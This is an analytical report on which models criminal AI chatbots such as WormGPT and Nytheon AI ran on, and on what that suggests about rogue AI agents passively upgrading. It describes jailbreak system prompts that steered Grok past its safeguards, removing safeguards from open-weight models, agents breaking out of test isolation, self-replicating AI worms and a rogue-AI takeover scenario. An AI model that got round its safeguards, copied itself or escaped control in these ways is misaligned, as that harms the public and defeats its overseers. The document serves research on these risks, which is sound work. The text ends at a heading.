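# How quickly criminals adopt new open-weight AI models, and what that suggests about rogue AI agents

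## What can criminals' AI tools tell us about rogue AI agents?

Since 2023, sellers on underground forums and messaging apps have offered fraudsters and hackers chatbots that will write the phishing emails and malicious code that ChatGPT declines to write. The sellers of the best-known chatbots used language models that companies or research groups had already made, and some switched to stronger models when they came out.

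That habit interests people who worry about AI agents that nobody controls. Like the criminals, such an agent would have no laboratory behind it and would have to use models that others publish. Nobody has yet observed one doing so. Criminals have left several years of evidence about which models they used and when, and some people use how quickly criminals switch models to guess how quickly an uncontrolled agent would.

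### Models, wrappers and agents

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file for download. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users can reach it only through the developer's website or API (a channel by which one program sends requests to another). The developer of a closed model can therefore refuse requests, log them, or shut down accounts. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these powers on release, because nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

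Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo that training in an open-weight model. Chris Canal, head of EquiStamp, which evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that well-known methods of removing safeguards generally work and that nobody has a robust defence for open-weight models. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that does not refuse, either because someone removed its safeguards or because it never had any.

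You can't tell much about the model inside a criminal chatbot from its name. The Decoder's *Cybercriminals are upgrading WormGPT with new AI models* describes a tool, offered through the messaging app Telegram, that borrowed the name of WormGPT, a criminal chatbot from 2023. The tool used the API of Elon Musk's company xAI to send each question to xAI's model Grok, along with instructions meant to get around Grok's safeguards. Grok was the tool's backend model, the model that actually produces the text. The rest of the tool was a wrapper, meaning an interface and some instructions around somebody else's model. A second tool with the same borrowed name ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The two products would look much alike to a buyer, but xAI can close the account behind the Grok tool, while Mistral AI can do nothing about a copy of Mixtral on someone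 else's computer.

A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it carries out the commands it writes, returns the results, and keeps instructions and notes for the next step. The software, instructions and notes together are called the scaffold. Because the scaffold is separate from the model, its owner can swap one model for another.

Criminals now use agents as well as chatbots. *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*, a Romanian news report from Știrile ProTV, describes an attack agent found by Anna Pham of the non-profit Malbear Labs. The agent ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It worked through more than 70 sessions over two weeks, refused nothing, and broke into a European telecoms provider and 13 related firms. The human operator mostly checked progress and set the next objective,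 and some of the operator's messages were only two words long. But Pham said the agent was not rogue, because it did exactly what its operator set it up to do.

A rogue agent here means an AI system that acts on its own, outside the control of any person or organisation. Journalists use the word more loosely. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes agents on a cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent that probed the protections of a mapping service while trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers who found them, roughly defines rogue behaviour as acting outside the bounds of a task. The zoo agents fit that definition but not the stricter one, because Tencent traced them to evaluations of other firms' models, so somebody was running them and could stop doing so.

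### Passive upgrading

Suppose a rogue agent existed, with a scaffold, some computers and an open-weight backend. It could try to become more capable by doing AI research, which is hard and expensive. Or it could rely on passive upgrading, which means waiting for a developer to release a better open-weight model, downloading it, and connecting it to the old scaffold with the old instructions and memory.

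An agent that can download its current model from a public site could in principle download a newer one the same way. Researchers have come close to this idea without quite stating it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which reports experiments with agents that break into a machine and copy themselves there, lists "model substitution" among the ways a capable system might make itself cheaper to run. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out that a self-copying program doesn't have to take its model with it, since it could download the weights again from a public site.

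People describe passive upgrading as a process that moves one way, and the reason is simple enough to write down. Give each open-weight model *i* a release date *r*ᵢ and a capability *c*ᵢ on some scale. The best model available to an outlaw at time *t* is then

O(*t*) = max { *c*ᵢ : *r*ᵢ ≤ *t* }.

The set of released open-weight models only grows, so its maximum capability, O(*t*), cannot fall. Copies of a model remain even if its developer goes bankrupt, regrets the release or deletes the download page. A government ban on all further releases would freeze O(*t*) at its current level. An outlaw using a closed model, however, loses access to it when the developer closes their account.

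The argument assumes that somebody has kept a copy of the best model. It also covers only what an agent could obtain, which may be more than it can run, because an agent that loses its large computers must fall back on a smaller model. Nor does it address relative strength, since defenders get better models too, and O(*t*) could rise slowly for years while falling further behind the best closed models.

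The rogue replication version of the fictional forecast *AI 2027* shows how a whole population of rogue AIs might upgrade in this way. Rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, after capable models are openly released, and number about 100,000 by November. Early in 2027, a much stronger model is stolen from its developer and leaks. It replaces most of the existing rogue AIs, and the population grows to about a million. The rogue AIs upgrade without doing any research, though the better model was leaked rather than openly released.

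### What anyone has observed

The scenario's date for the first rogue AIs has passed. News coverage up to December 2026 contains no documented population of rogue agents that upgrades itself, or even one that sustains itself without upgrades.

The year brought many headlines about escaped AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, in July OpenAI was testing its own agents for hacking ability when they got around their isolation and ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models. Mint's *A user's guide to the universe of rogue AI bots*, by two Wall Street Journal reporters, describes much the same pattern across the recent cases, in which testers set a model a hacking challenge in a simulation and the model strayed into the real world. Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the headlines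 into a break-out from containment, badly configured evaluations, a weakness in the trust between a coding tool and its host computer, and a controlled study. Sourbut (2026), who takes the subject more seriously than most, begins *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* by saying that rogue agents are here, but he counts only break-ins and break-outs as having happened. He writes that full escape is still hypothetical, though perhaps nearby.

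Outages in November at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and the bank JPMorgan Chase prompted a rumour that superintelligence might be to blame. The US homeland security secretary repeated the theory, which he had heard from a contact, but said he was 98 per cent certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that the explanations given later were a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

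Laboratory tests have gone further than real-world incidents. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It ran open-weight models on the computers it had taken over and used no commercial service, so a provider's refusals and usage limits could not stop it. They released it only on a test network. Zhou and Freeman found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. They expect models small enough for cheap household devices to do the same by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The tests left out some security steps, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), and did not show replication through commercial data centres.

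Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s and, more recently, networks of hijacked devices, was more critical of the study. He told Engadget that the break-in it relied on was trivial and that the result was not full propagation. He said the closest it came to self-improvement was when copies of a model left notes that helped later copies set themselves up. In the terms used here, the notes improved the scaffold but left the backend unchanged.

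The lack of reports is only moderate evidence that the phenomenon doesn't exist. The researchers who found the zoo agents suspect that other fleets are operating online undiscovered, and any competent small group of rogue agents would try to stay hidden. A population as large as the one in *AI 2027* would be much harder to miss. Either way, there is no series of upgrades to measure, so people look for a proxy.

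### The inference from criminals to agents

Criminals are the obvious group to compare with rogue AI agents, because both work outside the law and depend on models that other people make.

1. Criminals and rogue agents both lack secure access to closed models, and neither can train a model of their own.
2. Both can download whatever developers release.
3. Both gain from better models.
4. So the criminals' adoption lag, the time from a model's public release to its first known use by criminals, estimates the agents' adoption lag.

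Premise 1 depends on the word "secure". Criminals do reach closed models, as the tool built on Grok shows, so the premise holds only if such access is too fragile to rely on. One could test this by sorting criminal tools by backend, counting how many depend on a closed model, and recording how long each of those lasted before the developer cut it off. One would also look for a criminal tool whose makers trained its model from scratch instead of adapting an existing one. The argument is harder to apply to an AI system that steals its own weights from a closed developer, since it would start with a model that no criminal could download. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that the most capable models may also need specialised and much larger hardware to run.

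Hardware also bears on premise 2, because a model is easy to download but may not be easy to run. The useful evidence compares the machines that criminals and agents can get and keep with the machines that each new model requires. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a set of tests called RepliBench that covers part of this question. In an early round, models did well at obtaining computing power, for example at finding their way around a cloud provider's website, but poorly at copying themselves onto it and keeping access. Newer models have made those results out of date, but the test design is still good. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*, a Romanian article, stresses that providers require accounts, payments and identity checks, and adds that using hijacked machines might avoid the cost. Anthropic's team got a model to run, slowly,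 across 15 cheap Android TV boxes.

For premise 3, the evidence from criminals would be whether sellers who switch to a stronger backend charge more or keep more customers, and whether their customers steal more. A stronger backend may not help with phishing emails, which may already be good enough. Laboratory tests of agents can provide better evidence by keeping the scaffold fixed, changing only the backend, and counting successes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports a comparison close to this one. Current open-weight models could complete every step of breaking into simple targets and copying themselves, and the best models did so at substantially higher rates on the same targets.

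Statement 4 does not follow from the other three unless we also assume that whatever delays criminals would delay an agent by about as much. Two groups may have the same models to choose from, and want the better ones equally, but still adopt them at different speeds. One could test the assumption by splitting the criminals' lag into its parts: the days until somebody publishes an uncensored version, the wait for software that runs the new model on ordinary machines, and the weeks or months in which a seller does not notice the model or does not bother to switch. One could then ask which of these delays an agent would face, and time a test agent as it changes its own backend. Whether an agent would be faster or slower than criminals is disputed.

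### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

People who say that criminals are "six months behind" may be referring to the first criminal use of a model, the model that a typical criminal uses, or the gap between the criminals' model and the best existing model.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ for the same model and the same criminals. Suppose a developer releases the best open-weight model so far on 1 January, matching the level the best closed model reached on 1 July of the year before. One seller has a tool running on it by 1 February, and half of all sellers have switched to it by 1 July. The first criminal use then comes one month after release, and the typical criminal takes six months. The first seller is seven months behind the best closed model when the tool goes live, and the typical seller is twelve months behind when switching.

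These measures also respond to different causes. The date of first use depends on a single person, so it tends to come earlier when more criminals are trying. Researchers can establish only a date by which someone had used the model, and the true first use may have been earlier. The typical criminal's choice of model depends on habit, price and whether the old tool still does the job. Distance from the best model includes the open-closed gap, which is the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. Criminals can't shorten that gap by adopting models faster.

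The right comparison depends on the kind of rogue agent. A single agent of no special ability is most like the typical criminal. In a large population, copies that upgrade early outgrow the rest, so one early switch could be enough to change the whole population, and the first criminal use is the better guide. To judge whether defenders with the best closed models could cope, we need to know how far the agents are behind the best model, and the adoption lag is only part of that gap.

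## Which models did criminal AI tools run on in 2023?

Criminals are a good stand-in for a rogue agent only if they depend on open-weight models, as such an agent would. For 2023, the usual evidence that they did is a single chatbot, WormGPT. Its seller said it ran on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, but no one has independently confirmed this. The only team to examine which models a set of criminal tools from that year used found that nearly all ran on closed models.

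### Six weeks of WormGPT

The seller first mentioned WormGPT in March 2023 on the English-language site Hack Forums, saying it was in development. *Hype vs. Reality*, a report by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro, describes the interest this attracted. The launch advert went up on 28 June, according to SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026), and in it the seller called his tool the biggest enemy of ChatGPT. He offered replies of unlimited length, memory of the conversation, privacy, and answers to requests that ChatGPT refuses. A subscription cost about €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost €5,000. Cybersixgill, a company that monitors underground forums, saw an advert from 14 July that offered version 1 for the monthly fee and version 2 for the yearly fee, and promised that version 2 would always get updates first.

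WormGPT became famous that month, when the email security company SlashNext published a report on it by Daniel Kelley, a reformed criminal hacker. Security Boulevard reprinted the report as *WormGPT* (2023). Kelley and SlashNext got access to the tool through a forum and asked it for an email that would press an account manager into paying a fraudulent invoice. They found the result unsettling and concluded that WormGPT was much like ChatGPT without the ethical limits.

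SOCRadar counted more than a hundred outlets that covered the story, and the seller, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, began to back away from his own advertising. In an interview published on 8 August, he told the journalist Brian Krebs that roughly 200 customers had paid so far and that he had started to block some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime (Krebs on Security, 2023). He wanted people to see WormGPT as uncensored, not criminal, although in late July he had still been telling a forum user that its malware would evade most antivirus programs.

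He closed the project the same day and blamed the publicity. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, a November 2023 study of four criminal forums, reproduces the closing announcement. In it, the seller conceded that WormGPT was only an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anybody could do as well or better with a well-known jailbreak (an instruction written to get a model past its safeguards).

### Did it run on GPT-J?

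WormGPT's seller consistently said that it ran on GPT-J. On 14 July, someone on a Russian-language forum asked whether it used LLaMA or Alpaca, two newer models, and the advertiser answered that it used GPT-J. SOCRadar shows a July exchange, perhaps the same one, in which the developer gave the same answer and said that his training data came from several sources, with a focus on malware. In August he told Krebs that the service had used GPT-J since its launch, but he declined to discuss the source of its models. All of these claims come from one interested party.

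SlashNext's report is better evidence, because its researchers had used the tool. But Kelley stated as fact that the tool was based on GPT-J and described no test that could distinguish GPT-J from other models. A convincing email doesn't identify the model, since many models can write one. News coverage repeated the claim without adding to it. For example, Warminsky's *By criminals, for criminals* credited it to SlashNext's researchers.

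Other people tried to check and failed. The security company Trustwave had no copy of the tool to compare with the seller's screenshots, and wrote that it had no proof that WormGPT was real. Indiana University researchers tried to buy it for their study *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024). They paid in cryptocurrency on a website that promised to email access automatically once the payment cleared, but they never received it. Several forum users complained of the same thing. The researchers may not have been dealing with the original seller, though, because the shop page they cite is titled "Wormgpt v4 is here!", while the adverts of July 2023 offered only versions 1 and 2.

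GPT-J would have been an odd model to lie about, because it was two years old and a seller who wanted to impress buyers could have claimed to use LLaMA. But a seller who was secretly forwarding questions to ChatGPT would have needed some open-weight model to name, and this one insisted on the forum that WormGPT was not a ChatGPT jailbreak. Sancho and Ciancaglini, who were sceptical about almost every other tool, thought WormGPT was most likely the only real custom model on Hack Forums, but they relied on Krebs's interview for the detail that it was GPT-J.

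There is one small hint in the data of Lin and colleagues. They compared the malicious code that sellers showed off in their adverts with code from GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, which they had got to write malware with public jailbreaks. Their measure was the Jaccard similarity, which for two sets of code elements *A* and *B* is

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

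so that 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical. For four of the five tools whose adverts they examined, the average similarity to jailbroken GPT-3.5 was higher than the average similarity to other criminal tools. WormGPT was the exception, with 0.162 against GPT-3.5 and 0.170 against the other tools. The difference is tiny and the seller had picked the examples. It is weak evidence that WormGPT was something other than ChatGPT in disguise, and it doesn't help to decide whether the something was GPT-J. The attribution is probably right, but it remains unverified.

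Whichever model WormGPT ran on, people paid for it. Lin and colleagues found one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address that WormGPT used, which received 84 payments worth a total of $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They checked that the amounts fitted the advertised prices, but the fit can't be perfect if the total includes all 57 Ethereum payments, which would average only about $27 each, well below the price of a month's subscription. The payments also continued for five weeks after the seller announced the closure, so either he kept selling or somebody else was collecting under the name. A payment also doesn't prove that the buyer got a working tool, as the Indiana team had found themselves.

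### FraudGPT and the scam complaints

WormGPT's success inspired imitators within weeks, of which FraudGPT was the best known. The model it ran on was not known. The Hacker News (2023), citing research by the security firm Netenrich, reported that FraudGPT had been on sale since at least 22 July for $200 a month or $1,700 a year. The seller claimed more than 3,000 sales. Trustwave found monthly prices from $90 to $200 on different forums and channels. Its analyst Arthur Erzberger, quoted by SiliconANGLE, could not tell whether the prices differed because of the forums' rules, the seller's greed or an imitator.

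Lin and colleagues paid for FraudGPT too, and again received nothing. Sancho and Ciancaglini traced its adverts to a Telegram channel that also offered DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT, run by someone who claimed to be only a reseller. The adverts had disappeared by August. The two researchers found promotional material and demonstration videos, but no proof that any of the four tools worked. They also doubted that one group could have built four models at once, since WormGPT's developers had needed months to build one. They guessed that the tools passed customers' questions to ChatGPT or Google's Bard using stolen accounts and a jailbreak.

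Buyers suspected this too. Sophos found forum users who called both WormGPT and FraudGPT scams, and one whose WormGPT licence had stopped working. A user who tried the demo of another tool, XXXGPT, got refusals. According to SOCRadar, refusals revealed what many of these products ran on, because the disclaimers sounded like ChatGPT's. The evidence was clearer for Evil-GPT, which a seller offered for $10 on 9 August, the day after WormGPT closed. A forum member who tested it reported that it needed an OpenAI key, which is a paying customer's password for OpenAI's API.

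Sancho and Ciancaglini, two of the sceptics of 2023, found no meaningful discussion among criminals of the open-weight models Llama, Alpaca or Falcon, and concluded that ChatGPT already worked well enough for their needs. On two of the four forums Sophos studied, there were fewer than 100 posts about AI, against almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period. Sophos warned that criminals could have been discussing AI more actively in less visible places, but people who track each new model release would presumably leave some trace of it on the forums where they trade tools. A year later, Sophos's *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* found that many forum users remained sceptical, though interest had grown slightly.

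### The Malla study

Most of this evidence is hearsay from adverts and disappointed customers. Lin and colleagues were more systematic. They gathered 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and 12 October 2023. They searched for 145 keywords related to language models, filtered the results with GPT-4, and checked the remaining listings by hand. This left only 25 listings, which advertised 14 distinct services. The first appeared on 12 April 2023, and the number of listings rose from two to twelve within July and August.

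The team then tried to obtain all 14 services and got nine, two as free samples and seven by purchase. Of the other five, three took payment and delivered nothing (WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackHatGPT), and the seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious at the team's questions and refused to sell. The missing services include the two most famous names of the year, so the study's findings about backends cover only the less famous tools. The sample would also be biased if sellers with their own models were more careful about customers, or if sellers with no product were more likely to take the money and vanish.

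A second set of tools was free. Two public platforms, Poe and FlowGPT, let anybody build a chatbot on top of an existing model and share it. The researchers found 571 suspicious chatbots on these platforms and asked each one for malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites, sending every request three times. They kept the 198 that gave at least one usable answer, 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT.

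### How the researchers identified the backends

Identifying the models behind the 198 projects was easy, because the platforms list the model each chatbot uses. The paid services took more work. Two of them, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT, came as source code that included the name of the model it called. For the services that ran as websites, the team examined the traffic between their own browser and each site. Requests to EscapeGPT, for instance, contained the name of GPT-3.5. But the site's owner chooses that label, so it may be wrong, and the team could not tell from the servers which models EscapeGPT, DarkGPT and FreedomGPT were using.

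For those three, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. The six candidate models were GPT-J, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the older Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, an uncensored derivative of Meta's Llama 2, and a role-play model derived from the first Llama. The researchers sent each candidate 20 requests for malicious code at 21 randomness settings, repeating each combination six times. Six of the 15,120 queries failed. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its text and code, and trained the classifier to predict which model had written it.

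They tested it by five-fold cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the answers and testing on the remaining fifth, then repeating until every fifth had been tested. Precision and recall were both 0.87. Precision is the share of answers attributed to a model that came from it, and recall is the share of a model's answers that the classifier attributed to it. If the split was random, these scores may be too high, since the training data could include answers to the same requests at nearly identical settings.

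A more basic limit is that the list of candidates was closed. Given a set of answers *T* from an unknown service, a classifier of this kind returns

*k̂* = argmax P(*k* | *T*), for *k* among the six candidates,

and the six probabilities add up to 1. It has no way to answer "none of these". If a service had run on a seventh model, the classifier would still have named one of the six, probably the one whose style was nearest. The score of 0.87 gives no warning of this, because every answer in the test came from one of the six. The researchers had also picked the candidates from models that criminals were already known to use, so an unexpected backend had little chance of turning up.

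Other evidence matched the classifier's results, which makes them more credible. The classifier assigned EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5, as the traffic had suggested, and DarkGPT to Davinci-003, the model named on its chat page. It assigned FreedomGPT to the Llama 2 derivative, and FreedomGPT's public code contained a download link for that model. A program guessing at random among six models would match all three clues once in 216 attempts. A more serious concern than chance is that a different uncensored version of Llama 2 would very likely have got the same label, so the classifier is better evidence for the model family than for the specific model.

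FreedomGPT's test results can also be compared with those of the Llama 2 derivative, which the researchers ran themselves. For both, 87 per cent of the phishing emails were readable and none of the phishing websites worked. Their malicious code also compiled (passed the basic check that lets a program run) at similarly low rates.

### What the tools ran on

The table combines the backends listed in Lin and colleagues' paper with those in their conference slides, which mark the attributions based only on indirect evidence.

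| Service | Backend | Evidence for the backend | Working in March 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | GPT-3.5 (closed) | sold as jailbreak prompts | yes |
| MakerGPT | GPT-3.5 (closed) | sold as jailbreak prompts | yes |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 (closed) | hosting page | yes |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 (closed) | network traffic | no, website closed |
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 (closed) | network traffic, classifier | no, website closed |
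| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 (closed) | source code | no, model retired |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 (closed) | source code | no, model retired |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 (closed) | its own claim, classifier | no, model retired |
| FreedomGPT | Llama 2 derivative (open-weight) | download link, classifier | yes |

Most criminal AI tools in 2023 were wrappers around closed models. Eight of the nine services used a closed model from OpenAI. Among the 198 free projects, 174 used GPT-3.5, six used GPT-4, and 16 used versions of Claude, Anthropic's closed model. The other two used the open-weight role-play model.

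The free projects are weaker evidence for this than their number suggests, because their makers could choose only from the models that Poe and FlowGPT offered, and closed models were the easy choice there. The count also covers only tools that people sold or shared, so it would miss anyone who downloaded an open-weight model and used it at home. Such a user had less reason to pay for somebody else's wrapper.

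Lin and colleagues call any model that will produce harmful content without filtering "uncensored", whether or not its weights are public. They include Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, which nobody outside OpenAI could download. Their list of services gives an uncensored model for five of the nine samples, but only one of the nine used an open-weight model.

Tests of the tools suggest why sellers preferred closed models. When asked for malicious code, FreedomGPT, which used an open-weight model, returned code 90 per cent of the time, but the code compiled in only 21 per cent of attempts. Code from the three tools on the Davinci models compiled in 52 to 65 per cent of attempts. GPT-3.5 was capable enough but often refused, and results depended on the jailbreak. Of the tools that used it, EscapeGPT produced code that compiled in 67 per cent of attempts, and XXXGPT in 5 per cent. A seller in 2023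 could choose a competent model that sometimes refused or an open-weight model that complied but wrote worse code. The Davinci models were a convenient compromise because they wrote better code than FreedomGPT, and WolfGPT and Evil-GPT used them without a jailbreak.

Even the better tools were not very dangerous. The researchers asked all nine for programs to exploit two known security flaws. Of the 50 attempts, 22 compiled and none broke into the vulnerable system. In a survey with 83 usable responses, people recognised 78 per cent of the tools' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69 per cent of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The researchers found no match for the tools' output among real phishing pages and reported malware, though they had only their own samples to compare and just 71 real emails. A higher price did not mean a better tool. BadGPT, at $120 a month, did worse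 than Evil-GPT, which cost $10 once.

### The shutdown of January 2024

On 4 January 2024, OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 for all its customers. This created a natural experiment, because three criminal services, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, lost their backend at the same moment for a reason unrelated to them. Their owners could have moved to GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak, as five of the other services did, or to an open-weight model, as FreedomGPT had. All three services had stopped working when the researchers checked again in March 2024.

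Customers had not lost interest in the three tools, which had all been getting steady positive reviews. But two of the sellers had little reason to do more work, because WolfGPT and Evil-GPT were one-off purchases, at $150 and $10, and buyers already had the code. DarkGPT is stronger evidence because it charged $0.78 for every 50 messages. Its owner lost income every day it was down, yet did not replace the model within about two months. This is only one seller, who may have lost interest before January. Still, the sellers did not switch even to a comparable model to keep a product working, which fits badly with the idea that criminals upgrade whenever they can.

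By March, four of the nine services still worked. Three used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had not retired, and the fourth was FreedomGPT. The other two that closed, BadGPT and EscapeGPT, did so because their websites went down. The adverts did not reflect the closures, since 24 of the 25 listings were still up.

The episode gives only partial support to the assumption that criminals lack secure access to closed models. Three services lost their access overnight, but none of the nine is known to have failed because a developer found a criminal customer and cut them off. The hosting platforms' rules also had little effect. The team reported its findings to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November, but by March 2024 about 86 per cent of the malicious projects on FlowGPT and 70 per cent of those on Poe were still available. XXXGPT's demonstration account on Poe openly broke the platform's rules,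 but it stayed up from July 2023 until the observations ended in March 2024.

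## Which models have criminal AI tools run on since 2024?

Criminal sellers have used a wider mix of models since 2023, when eight of the nine paid services in the Indiana University study ran on closed models from OpenAI. Of nine well-documented tools reported by researchers since then, five used closed models and four used open-weight ones. The evidence for these attributions varies a lot in quality, since some comes from the tool's code and some is only a chatbot's answer to a researcher who asked what it was.

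### Two more tools called WormGPT

The claim that criminals moved from GPT-J to Mixtral comes from the network security company Cato Networks. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, examined two chatbots that different sellers had advertised as WormGPT on the underground forum BreachForums, one on 26 October 2024 and the other on 25 February 2025. Customers used both chatbots through Telegram, where the October seller's channel had about 7,500 members. Simonovich got access to both, asked each for a phishing email and a script to collect passwords from a Windows 11 computer, and then tried to find out which models they ran on.

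He did this mainly by getting the chatbots to reveal their system prompts. A system prompt is text that a tool's owner places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Customers don't normally see it, but they can sometimes get the model to repeat it.

The February tool answered that it ran on Grok. A few days later, Simonovich obtained its system prompt, which gave the model a character to play and told it to ignore Grok's safeguards. A few days after that, he obtained a different version, in which the seller had tried to stop the model from revealing its instructions. He concluded that the seller was passing customers' questions to xAI's API.

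The October tool's system prompt included an instruction not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model". Mixtral is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only some of its specialised sub-networks, called experts, for each short piece of text. The chatbot's output also listed two active experts and eight key-value heads (parts of the mechanism that draws on earlier text), which fits Mixtral. Simonovich concluded with high confidence that the tool ran on Mixtral.

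### How much the chatbots' answers prove

A model's answer about its own identity can come only from its training and system prompt, and it is sometimes wrong because the training data included another chatbot's answers. The wrong name is usually ChatGPT, whose output is all over the web. "Grok" would have been a less likely mistake in early 2025, so the February tool's answer probably deserves some trust.

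For the October tool, Simonovich had two pieces of evidence, but they are not independent. Let *M* be the hypothesis that the tool ran on Mixtral, E₁ the mention of Mixtral in the system prompt, and E₂ the technical details. Then

odds(*M* | E₁, E₂) = odds(*M*) × [P(E₁ | *M*) / P(E₁ | not *M*)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, *M*) / P(E₂ | E₁, not *M*)].

The last ratio is probably close to 1, because Mixtral's design is public, and another model that had learned about it and whose system prompt mentioned Mixtral could have recited the same figures. The evidence that the model is Mixtral therefore comes almost entirely from the system prompt. That evidence is fairly good, because an instruction not to sound like Mixtral is useful only if the model is Mixtral, and the seller had hidden the instruction from customers.

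Simonovich considered whether the line might be left over from an earlier version or planted to mislead, and he dismissed both possibilities based on the technical details, which are too weak to rule out either. A leftover line would still mean that the tool had once run on Mixtral, though perhaps not when he tested it. A better check would have been to send the same questions to Mixtral and compare the answers, much as the Indiana team did with its six candidate models, but Simonovich reports no such comparison.

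The date is also uncertain. The advert is from October 2024, but Simonovich published in June 2025 and does not say when he ran his tests. The owner of a wrapper can change its backend without telling anyone, so the study shows only that the tool probably ran on Mixtral by June 2025.

He also doesn't say which Mixtral it was. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 and the larger Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024. Both use two active experts and eight key-value heads, so the details fit either. He thought the seller had likely trained the model further on criminal material, but the system prompt would be enough to explain the behaviour he describes. It is unclear whether the seller ran a copy of Mixtral or paid a hosting company to run it.

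The Grok tool is probably not a case of open-weight adoption. xAI had published the weights of its first Grok model in March 2024, so a seller could have run a copy. But that model had 314 billion parameters and had not been trained for conversation, which makes it an unlikely choice for a Telegram chatbot. The seller much more likely used xAI's API. If so, the seller chose a paid service whose owner could close the account, even though Mixtral and newer open-weight models were free to download.

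### A name that any seller can use

No one has shown that the WormGPT tools that ran on GPT-J in 2023, Mixtral in 2024 and Grok in 2025 were versions of a single product. The original seller closed WormGPT in August 2023. The two later tools came from different accounts on a different forum, and Simonovich does not connect them with the original seller or with each other. He describes WormGPT as a brand name for a class of uncensored tools.

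Another seller was using the WormGPT name by autumn 2025. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a tool whose Telegram channel used the name WormGPT 4, with sales campaigns starting around 27 September. It cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access. The "4" isn't evidence that it descended from an earlier WormGPT, because the Indiana researchers had already found a shop page announcing a fourth version in 2023.

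Newcomers who build on whatever is good at the time can move a whole market to newer models, even if no existing seller ever changes backend. The three tools are evidence about which models newcomers choose, but not about how long an operator with a working tool takes to replace its model. The comparison with rogue agents needs that second measurement, because it concerns passive upgrading.

The criminal AI tools whose underlying models are known don't support CyberScoop's claim, in its article on the Cato study, that such tools are usually assembled from open-source models. The claim may be true of the many small tools that no researcher has examined.

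### A platform built on downloaded models

The clearest case of criminals running open-weight models themselves is Nytheon AI, a site on the anonymous Tor network. In *Uncovering Nytheon AI*, Simonovich (2025) reported that its operators had promoted it on Telegram channels and on XSS, a Russian hacking forum. He judged from their dialect that at least one was a Russian speaker from a former Soviet country.

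Nytheon AI offered six models under its own names. The largest, with 20.9 billion parameters, was a version of Reka Flash 3, sold for step-by-step reasoning. Two came from Meta's Llama 3.2 family, one for writing long texts and the other for reading images. A version of Google's Gemma 3 summarised and translated documents. A version of Alibaba's Qwen2 with only 1.8 billion parameters wrote code and could run on a gaming computer's graphics card. These five shared a system prompt of about 1,000 tokens with instructions to comply with illegal requests. The sixth was a Llama model that the operators had left almost unchanged, with its safeguards still in place. Simonovich thought the operators kept it for when they needed to look legitimate.

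This identification is much stronger than the one for the Mixtral tool. Simonovich examined the site's code and network traffic, and he retrieved data from its server showing the models' origins and sizes, which the product names concealed from customers. The site ran the models on its own model server, so no developer could have cut off its access to them by closing an account. Its software could also forward questions to outside services, and some of its extra functions, such as speech recognition, were built to use commercial ones.

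The operators seem to have done little of the technical work. One of the models came from Hugging Face with "Uncensored" already in its name. Simonovich estimated that training a model from scratch could cost tens of millions of dollars, and concluded that criminals use free ones for that reason. The operators had probably also installed Open WebUI, a free chat interface, and kept it up to date, which anyone can do. Simonovich took five software updates in nine days as a sign of active development, but the version numbers and new features closely match those of Open WebUI in April 2025. The updates don't show how often the operators changed their models.

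Still, they had clearly been watching releases. Gemma 3 and Reka Flash 3 had both come out that spring, though the Qwen2 family dated from the year before. Nytheon AI shows that some criminals pick up new open-weight models within months. Simonovich describes the collection at only one point in time, so we can't tell from it whether they replaced old models with new ones.

### Tools that conceal their backend

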